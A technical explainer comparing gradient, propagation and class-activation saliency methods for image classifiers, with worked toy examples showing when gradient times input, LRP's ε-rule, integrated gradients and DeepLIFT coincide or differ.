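# How gradient, propagation and class-activation saliency methods compare on image classifiers

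## What saliency maps are and what it means to compare them

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its importance to an image classifier's output. Displayed as a heatmap over the image, it should show what the classifier used, such as a bird rather than the branch it is sitting on. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps for a deep convolutional network by ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the score of one class. Dozens of methods have followed, and they often produce different maps for the same prediction. Most of the evidence on which methods to trust comes from convolutional networks, even though a different design, the vision transformer, now dominates computer vision, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explainability Transfer?*.

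### How a convolutional classifier scores an image

The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by replacing each small block with its average or its largest value. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so their outputs depend on larger and larger parts of the image. The final layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits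 into probabilities that add up to one.

Most of the network's computation is weighted addition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a convolution amounts to a matrix multiplication and that average pooling is also linear. The non-linearity comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. Tiny changes to an image usually don't switch any ReLU from one state to the other, so for those changes the network behaves like a linear function with one weight per input number. These weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the input numbers.

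The backward pass computes the derivatives of the logit with respect to all the pixels in one sweep. At a convolution, it sends each derivative back through the same weights. At a ReLU, it passes the derivative only if the input was positive in the forward pass. At a max-pooling layer, it passes the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value.

A strip of four grey pixels with brightness 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 can illustrate both the forward and backward passes. A filter with weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, giving −0.1, 0.7 and −0.1. The ReLU turns these into 0, 0.7 and 0, which sum to a logit of 0.7. In the backward pass, the ReLU lets the gradient through only at the middle output. The derivative of the logit is therefore −1 for the second pixel, +1 for the third and 0 for the outer two, so the logit rises if the third pixel gets brighter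 and falls if the second does.

The two non-zero values are on the edge between dark and bright. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) analysed the two-dimensional version of this toy example, with one filter, a ReLU and a sum. They found that the derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. Edges therefore stand out even when the filter is random, so a map can trace the outline of an object that the network has learned nothing about.

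Before computing a saliency map, one must choose whether to explain the class's logit or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits, because a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to react to a planted trigger pattern, so that they knew which pixels had caused the prediction. Class-activation methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, and methods that accumulate gradients along a path tended to do better with logits. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

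### From derivatives to a heatmap

A colour image yields three derivatives per pixel, some of them negative, and a heatmap has room for one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, list four ways of merging the channels and warn that the choice can change what a map means. Three invented pixels make the difference visible:

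| Derivatives (red, green, blue) | Mean | Maximum | Largest absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel P: 0.6, −0.5, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Pixel Q: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pixel R: −0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Pixel R ranks last under the mean and first under the largest absolute value. Pixel P gets a value of zero under the mean because its channel values cancel. Summing the channels ranks the pixels in the same order as the mean. Some methods also satisfy completeness, meaning that their values add up to the output for the image minus the output for a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Summing the channels preserves this property, but taking absolute values breaks it.

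Whether the derivative's sign is worth keeping depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white on black, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they got clearer maps by taking absolute values. They explain that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although the class is the same.

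Yang and colleagues measured how taking absolute values affects a method's score. All three of their gradient-based methods located the planted trigger better with absolute values on all three datasets, while the score of Grad-CAM, the best-known class-activation method, hardly changed. They then used absolute values for the gradient-based methods and signed values for the rest. This choice is defensible because it scores each family in its better form, but a benchmark that treated every map the same way could rank the same methods differently on the same networks.

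Scaling also affects how a heatmap looks. A few pixels often have derivatives far larger than the rest, which can make the heatmap almost entirely black unless values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile. Tětková and colleagues warn that if software scales each heatmap to its own maximum, two maps with very different magnitudes look equally intense.

### The three families

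Gradient methods start from the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. Variants average this derivative over noisy copies of the image, multiply it by the pixel's value, or accumulate it along a path from a baseline to the image.

Propagation methods, most notably layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the logit itself back through the network, using a rule to divide it among the inputs of each layer. These rules differ in how they treat negative contributions, and some drop them entirely.

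Class-activation methods add up the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weighting each one by its importance to the class. The resulting map is coarse, with a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 image in the standard network ResNet-50, so software enlarges it into smooth blobs.

### Three senses of agreement

Agreement can mean several things when comparing saliency methods. Map agreement means two methods draw similar maps. Score agreement means two methods get similar values on some metric. Ranking agreement means two evaluations put the methods in the same order.

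Researchers measure map agreement mostly with three numbers, all of which *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the values of two maps follow a straight line, by dividing their covariance by the product of their standard deviations.
- Spearman rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order.
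- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps, usually within small windows, and reaches 1 when the maps are identical.

Now take a classifier that simply adds up contributions of 4, 3, 3, 4 and 0 from five pixels, for a logit of 14. Methods A and B draw these maps:

| Pixel | Contribution | Map A | Map B | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared difference |
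|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation between two maps of N pixels is 1 − 6S / (N(N² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here S is 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. The Pearson correlation between the same maps is slightly negative, at −0.19.

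Suppose a metric removes pixels one by one, in order of their value in the map from highest to lowest, and records the logit after each removal. Under both map A and map B, the logit falls from 14 to 10, 7, 4, 0 and 0. The two maps get identical scores even though they don't agree at all. But if a metric depends only on the map, the image and the network, identical maps always get identical scores.

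A third method, C, reports the true contributions. Removing pixels in C's order lowers the logit faster, to 10, 6, 3 and 0, so this metric ranks C first and ties A with B. A second metric might measure the share of each map's total that falls inside a box drawn around pixels 1 and 2. It would rank the same maps differently, with A first at 76 per cent, C second at 50 and B last at 24.

When two saliency maps are compared, Spearman correlation is unaffected by any change that preserves the order of the pixel values, while SSIM depends on how the maps were scaled. Most pixels in a real image's map have values near zero, so the order among pixels that barely matter can dominate a rank correlation.

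Signs can affect a comparison even more. If every value in a map changes sign, the new map's signed Spearman correlation with the original is −1, while the correlation of absolute values is 1. Adebayo and colleagues found a milder disagreement when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. For gradient times input (the derivative multiplied by the pixel's value), the maps still showed the outline of a bird and the absolute rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at once. A paper that reports a rank correlation therefore needs to specify whether it used signed or absolute values.

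Saliency maps from different methods often agree poorly in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

### Why no answer key exists

When two saliency maps disagree about what a network used to classify an image, nobody has a record of what it used to check them against. Vision researchers also use the word "saliency" for predictions of where people will look in a picture, which can be checked. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compares such predictions with recorded eye fixations.

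Saliency maps are hard to compare partly because a prediction doesn't determine a unique map. Wang and colleagues note that a map has one unknown for each input number but only the single prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps add up to that prediction. Researchers therefore impose further conditions, and methods differ in which ones they meet. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which conditions one prefers. That seems right when both maps measure well-defined quantities, but a map that barely responds to the network is still flawed.

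The object's location in the photograph can't settle whether a saliency map is correct either, because the network may have used something else. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, which can pick up on the highway behind the cars. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that networks can classify images fairly well from backgrounds alone; one network labelled a picture "insect" after the insect had been removed. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that a ResNet-50 still recognised an axolotl, a kind of salamander, when a mask covered the animal. A map that highlights the axolotl's surroundings may therefore look wrong but correctly show what the network used.

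*ImageNet-Hard* also estimates that, with the best choice of zoom, only about 3 per cent of images needed their background for a correct label. So the network could often have done without the signal in the background, and an observer cannot tell from the photograph whether it used that signal. Nor can an observer tell whether the network relied on the object's texture or its shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2018 that ImageNet networks are biased towards texture over shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this, based on experiments that suppress one kind of feature at a time. Specialists still disagree about what these networks use in general, so a glance at a heatmap will not settle what a network used for one image.

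Even subject experts struggle to draw the right map. Tětková and colleagues studied barley kernels with two kinds of defect. Pink fusarium, a fungal infection, often tints the whole kernel, so perhaps the whole kernel is the explanation. When a kernel has lost part of its husk, an annotator could mark the bare patch or its border. The team kept only images where the annotation seemed obvious, 173 for one defect and 145 for the other, and one person marked them all. These annotations are a usable reference, but only for what a person would point to.

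### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that this confusion treats as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language, but the distinction applies equally to images. Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of an edge detector was strikingly similar to some saliency maps. That output is plausible, but it cannot be faithful because an edge detector doesn't use the network at all. The speckle in a raw gradient map may be faithful but implausible. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, though they suspected that the speckle came from meaningless local jumps in the derivative.

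Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-supplied labels, because both reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

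They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail to match the model on some input, and a single counterexample proves little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. On that view, a method may correctly rank high on one network and low on another.

Only indirect evidence remains, such as the effect of deleting the pixels that a map marks as important. Each of these tests relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, reports that conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model, and that validating such tests is still an open problem.

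## Gradient methods and the propagation rules that nearly equal them

We can compare some saliency methods from their formulas alone. Several seemingly unrelated gradient and propagation methods proposed between 2013 and 2017 give identical maps on certain networks. A single bias (a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum) is enough to make the maps differ on other networks.

### The plain gradient

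A plain gradient map shows the derivative of the logit S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Its main weaknesses are saturation and noise.

Because of saturation, a pixel can strongly affect the output and still have a derivative of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map is blank, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

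To investigate noise, Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image very slightly in a random direction. The start and end images looked the same to a human, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply along the way. They point out that nothing in ordinary training makes derivatives vary smoothly.

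### Gradient times input, and two meanings of importance

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. The product estimates how far the logit would fall if the pixel became zero, assuming the logit kept changing at its current rate. The method takes about as much computation as the plain gradient.

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the map measures. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, most of the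 final $115,000 comes from the first, which contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000, while the second contributes 10 × 1,000 = $10,000 (misprinted in the paper as $1,000).

Both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution, which describes the effect of tiny changes, and the contributions a global attribution, which describes the effect of an input's presence compared with a baseline. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are local, while gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT are global. Both kinds of attribution concern a single image, but *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses "global" for explanations of a model's overall behaviour.

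This distinction matters for any benchmark that includes both kinds. A metric that deletes pixels measures something close to a global attribution, so a plain gradient map may score badly on it even if the map contains no error.

Gradient times input always assigns zero importance to a pixel with the value zero. If black is encoded as 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues note. Preprocessing determines which pixels have the value zero. Ancona and colleagues scaled their MNIST images so that the background was −1 and the digit's strokes were +1, which puts zero at mid-grey. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that a sharp edge in such a map may come from the photograph and not from the gradient. Multiplying by the input also doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient times any input is still zero.

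### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients repairs saturation by looking at the whole way from a baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues define the value for pixel i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x.

In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. The method satisfies completeness in general because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends.

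Integrated gradients takes more computing time than a single gradient. Software approximates the average gradient with a sum over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value. They recommend comparing the map's sum with the change in output and adding steps if the two don't match.

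The user also has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, because it scores near zero and shows nothing. A low score alone isn't enough, because an attacker can slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and a map computed from that baseline could contain artefacts of the altered photograph. Sarpong and Commey show how much the result depends on the baseline, using the function x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each input ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 with the baseline (1, 0). In both cases the values correctly sum to 1, the change in the function from the baseline to the input.

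Even with a fixed baseline, many paths lead to the image, and all of them satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from other sets of conditions. Neither result rules out other reasonable methods, because averaging over several paths can also satisfy the conditions in the original proof. For example, for the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

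### SmoothGrad

To reduce noise in the gradient map, SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with a noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

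Judged by eye on a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially when the object stood in front of a uniform background. This is evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed maps over noisy copies of an image gives, in the limit of many copies, the exact gradient of a smoothed model. That model's output is the original network's average logit over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different function from the one that classified the image. If the maps are converted to absolute values before averaging, the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a fuller theory of why adding noise to inputs removes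 noise from maps.

The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the range that a real image can have, where the network's behaviour means little. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such samples and puts the proportion at up to 12.6 per cent. SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation unless the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the example with x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never bring x below 1, so the averaged derivative would still be practically zero.

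### The ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) instead divided up the logit itself, layer by layer, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The share that a unit or pixel receives is called its relevance.

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to follow the procedure. The image is x = (2, 1), and the network computes

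- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- S = 2·h₁ + h₂ = 5

Both ReLUs are active, so the derivatives of S are 2 + 1 = 3 for x₁ and −2 + 1 = −1 for x₂. Gradient times input is therefore (6, −1).

Under LRP's ε-rule, every unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to the unit's weighted sum:

1. The output starts with a relevance of 5, the logit. Of this sum, h₁ contributed 2 × 1 = 2 and h₂ contributed 3, so they receive 2 and 3.
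2. The weighted sum inside h₁ was 1, made up of +2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. So x₁ receives 2/1 of the unit's relevance, which is 4, and x₂ receives −1/1 of it, which is −2.
3. The weighted sum inside h₂ was 3, made up of 2 and 1, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 1.
4. Adding up, x₁ gets 4 + 2 = 6 and x₂ gets −2 + 1 = −1.

In general, if unit j has relevance Rⱼ and weighted sum zⱼ (including its bias), and input i contributed zᵢⱼ to that sum, then input i receives

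zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ.

The small number ε prevents division by a near-zero sum when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The example used ε = 0.

The result equals gradient times input, and this is no accident. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved it for networks with ReLUs or other piecewise-linear activations. The proof rests on a cancellation. What x₁ receives by way of h₁ is

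(2 / 1) × (2·1 / 5) × 5 = 4.

The 5s cancel, and so does the value of h₁, which appears once as a denominator (the 1 in 2/1) and once as a factor (the 1 in 2·1). This leaves only the pixel's value, 2, and the weights along the route, 1 and 2. In a deeper network, the value of every active hidden unit cancels in the same way. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so it receives no relevance, just as it passes no gradient. Each pixel's relevance is therefore its value multiplied by the gradient, which is the sum, over all active routes, of the product of the weights along each route. The argument covers a whole convolutional network, because convolutions are also weighted sums and max-pooling sends everything to the winning position in both methods.

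Because of this equality, an ordinary backward pass through a ReLU network gives the ε = 0 result without any division. This avoids the numerical instability that ε was meant to prevent. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) instead redefines contribution so that the calculation never divides by values near zero.

In practice people often use LRP with a larger ε, which makes it a different method. With ε = 1 at every unit, the little network gives about (2.9, −0.2) instead of (6, −1), and 46 per cent of the logit is lost. The routes through h₁ shrink more than those through h₂ because h₁'s weighted sum is smaller. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports results for networks trained with a penalty on saliency maps that highlight the background. Training converged better and made the networks more resistant to misleading backgrounds with a non-zero ε than with ε = 0,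 gradient times input or the plain gradient.

Many users also switch rules from layer to layer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule with ε = 1 only in the final, fully connected layer and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The proof doesn't apply to maps made this way. One reason for mixing rules is that the ε-rule, like gradient times input, can't assign any relevance to an input of zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) points out this limitation and recommends special rules for the first layer.

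### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) traces the difference between an image's logit and a reference image's logit back to the differences between the two images. The user picks the reference image, which plays the same part as the baseline in integrated gradients, and runs it through the network to record every unit's reference value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses all zeros as the reference for MNIST digits, because that is the background.

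For each step of the computation, DeepLIFT defines a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of difference in the input. At a weighted sum the multiplier is simply the weight. At a ReLU or another activation function f, the Rescale rule sets it to

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where z is the unit's weighted sum for the image and z̄ is the sum for the reference. Multipliers combine along routes through the network just as derivatives do in the chain rule. At the end, each pixel's multiplier times its difference from the reference gives the pixel's value in the map.

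With a reference of (0, 0), both hidden units of the example network have reference sums of zero. The ReLU multipliers are (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 and (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1. The pixels' multipliers are therefore 3 and −1, and the map is again (6, −1).

The Rescale rule uses one extra forward pass, for the reference, to handle saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which reaches its maximum once the inputs sum to 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero. Setting either input alone to zero doesn't change the output, so a method that removes one pixel at a time would also give both inputs a score of zero. DeepLIFT compares (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0) and gives each input ½.

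DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps. The output of a single ReLU with input x and a bias of −10 is zero until x reaches 10, then rises gradually. Just past that point, gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 for x and assigns −10 to the bias, although the output has hardly changed. DeepLIFT assigns x a small value, equal to the output. It never assigns anything to a bias, because a bias is the same for the image and the reference, so it cancels in the difference.

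When a network computes min(x₁, x₂) with a subtraction and a ReLU, the Rescale rule credits only the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. To address this weakness, Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative differences separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) documents both rules for people who want to run them. The results below concern only Rescale.

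### One backward pass with a different ratio

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP's ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both backpropagation with a ratio in place of each activation function's derivative f′(z). For the ε-rule (with negligible ε), the ratio is f(z)/z, the unit's output divided by its input. For DeepLIFT, it is (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's input when the network processes the baseline image. The ε-rule then multiplies the result by the pixel's value, while DeepLIFT multiplies it by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In TensorFlow, implementing the ε-rule takes about five lines of code that redefine the activation's gradient.

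Whether the methods agree at a given unit therefore depends on three numbers, shown here for a few cases:

| Activation and weighted sum | Derivative | ε-rule ratio | DeepLIFT ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, z = 3, reference 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, z = 0.5, reference −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tanh, z = 3, reference 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sigmoid, z = 0.01, reference 0 | 0.25 | 50.25 | 0.25 |

For an active ReLU the output equals the input, so the ε-rule's ratio is 1, the same as the derivative. Tanh is S-shaped, passes through zero and flattens out. At z = 3 its derivative is almost zero, but the other two ratios are still well above zero. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so dividing output by input gives a very large ratio when the input is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful maps on networks with such activations, because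 nearly all the relevance went to a few pixels.

### When the methods coincide

The equivalences all have conditions, and these are easy to lose in retelling:

- The ε-rule equals gradient times input if every activation is a ReLU, every layer uses the ε-rule, ε is negligible, and the denominators include the biases. The biases can have any value.
- The ε-rule equals DeepLIFT if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and every activation function outputs zero for an input of zero, as ReLU and tanh do.
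- Integrated gradients equals gradient times input if the network has only ReLUs and no biases and the baseline is zero. Dimming the image then shrinks every weighted sum by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path and the gradient stays constant.
- DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients in any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Along a straight path each unit's weighted sum changes at a steady rate, so the average derivative at the unit is exactly DeepLIFT's ratio.

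Adding a bias of −0.5 to h₁ in the example network shows how a bias affects the attributions. Now h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) = 0.5, and the logit drops to 4. Both ReLUs are still active, so the gradient is still (3, −1) and gradient times input is still (6, −1). The ε-rule gives the same attributions and assigns the missing −1 to the bias. Integrated gradients follows the path from (0, 0), where h₁ is off for the first half and on for the second. Its average derivative is therefore ½, which is also DeepLIFT's ratio, (0.5 − 0)/(0.5 − (−0.5)). The averaged derivatives of the logit are 2·½ + 1 = 2 for x₁ and −2·½ + 1 = 0 for x₂. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (4, 0) for both methods.

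The methods also give different results when the baseline is non-zero. The last column below uses the original network without the bias but with the baseline (1, 1).

| Method | No bias, baseline (0, 0) | Bias of −0.5, baseline (0, 0) | No bias, baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (6, −1) | (6, −1) | (6, −1) |
| ε-rule | (6, −1) | (6, −1) | (6, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, −1) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
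| DeepLIFT | (6, −1) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Logit minus logit at baseline | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With the bias, two of the methods count the second pixel as evidence against the class, and the other two count it as irrelevant. Only the attributions from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT sum to the change in the logit in every column.

Standard image classifiers have biases, or normalization layers that add constants in the same way. For a typical convolutional network with ReLUs, gradient times input and the ε-rule are therefore the same method, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differ from it and, in general, from each other. In their survey, Nielsen and colleagues state without conditions that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which contradicts the middle column. Sarpong and Commey state the equality between the ε-rule and gradient times input only for networks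 without biases, although the 2016 proof also covers networks with biases.

That proof requires the denominator to include the bias. If software leaves it out, all the relevance of h₁ in the modified network goes to the two pixels, and the ε-rule gives (4, 0) instead of (6, −1). Two programs that both offer "LRP-ε" can therefore give the same pixel different signs. Benchmark labels can also mislead. In their 2017 experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues ran gradient times input in place of LRP because they knew of no LRP implementation for graphics processors.

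The treatment of biases also clears up an apparent contradiction in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical maps, a condition they call implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it automatically. They report that DeepLIFT and LRP don't, and give this pair of networks, which compute the same function:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
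- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), f and g both output 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. It multiplies ratios that are averages at single units, and in g two ReLUs follow one another on the route from x₁. The product of two averages usually differs from the average of the product. If the denominators in LRP's ε-rule omit the bias, the rule gives the same two maps as DeepLIFT. If they include it, the rule gives (3, −1) for both networks, as it must if it equals gradient times input. So on ReLU networks the objection holds against the ε-rule only when the bias is omitted. It also holds against DeepLIFT, although Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant.

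### The Sensitivity-n experiment

Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods on trained networks, using a property called Sensitivity-n. A map has this property if, for every set of n pixels, the map's values for those pixels add up to the fall in the logit when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of pixels, this is completeness. Occlusion-1 has the property for n = 1 by definition, because it sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the fall.

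The example network with the bias shows why no method does well at every size:

| Pixels set to zero | Fall in the logit | Gradient times input, ε-rule | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Occlusion-1 correctly measures the effect of removing either pixel alone, but its two values don't add up to the effect of removing both. The values from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do add up to that effect, but they don't match the effect of removing each pixel alone. Errors like these are unavoidable in a nonlinear model because one number per pixel can't express how pixels act together. Ancona and colleagues prove that all five methods have Sensitivity-n for every n if the model is linear, and that otherwise none of them does.

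Since no method can pass outright, they measured how close each one comes. For a given image and n, they drew 100 random subsets of n pixels and computed the Pearson correlation between the sum of the map's values in each subset and the actual change in output. They repeated this for n from one pixel to about 80 per cent of the image, and averaged over about a thousand samples from each dataset. The image classifiers were two kinds of network trained on MNIST, each with four activation functions; a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10; and the much larger Inception V3 for ImageNet. They also tested two networks that classify film reviews.

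Several of the resulting curves coincide:

- Gradient times input and the ε-rule have the same curve on every network whose activations are all ReLUs. With sigmoid activations, or with softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), the ε-rule breaks down.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have very similar curves, except on a film-review network that multiplies units together. There DeepLIFT no longer satisfies completeness.
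- All methods have the same curve on a shallow film-review network, with a correlation near the maximum for almost every n. The network behaves almost linearly, adding up the effects of single words.

Occlusion-1 did best for the smallest subsets and declined steadily as the subset size n grew. For larger subsets, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP.

The first of these coincidences follows from the formulas, so the experiment only confirms that the software works. The similarity between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT is an empirical finding, but it is a similarity in scores, and methods with similar scores can still produce different maps. Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT is a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients. That seems reasonable for networks like theirs, given how closely the two formulas are related, though Pearson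 correlation would be the same even if one method's values were all twice as large as the other's.

The results were less encouraging for Inception V3, where all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. This is consistent with the speckled look of their maps. Ancona and colleagues scaled the images from −1 to 1 and removed pixels by setting them to zero, which turned them mid-grey. A different replacement colour might have changed the curves.

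Methods can legitimately disagree, as one MNIST image of a zero shows. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle, and Occlusion-1 didn't. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in each method's order of importance, Occlusion-1's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. Changing a single pixel in the gap makes little difference, but filling in many of them removes the evidence for a zero.

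### Unifications based on Taylor expansions

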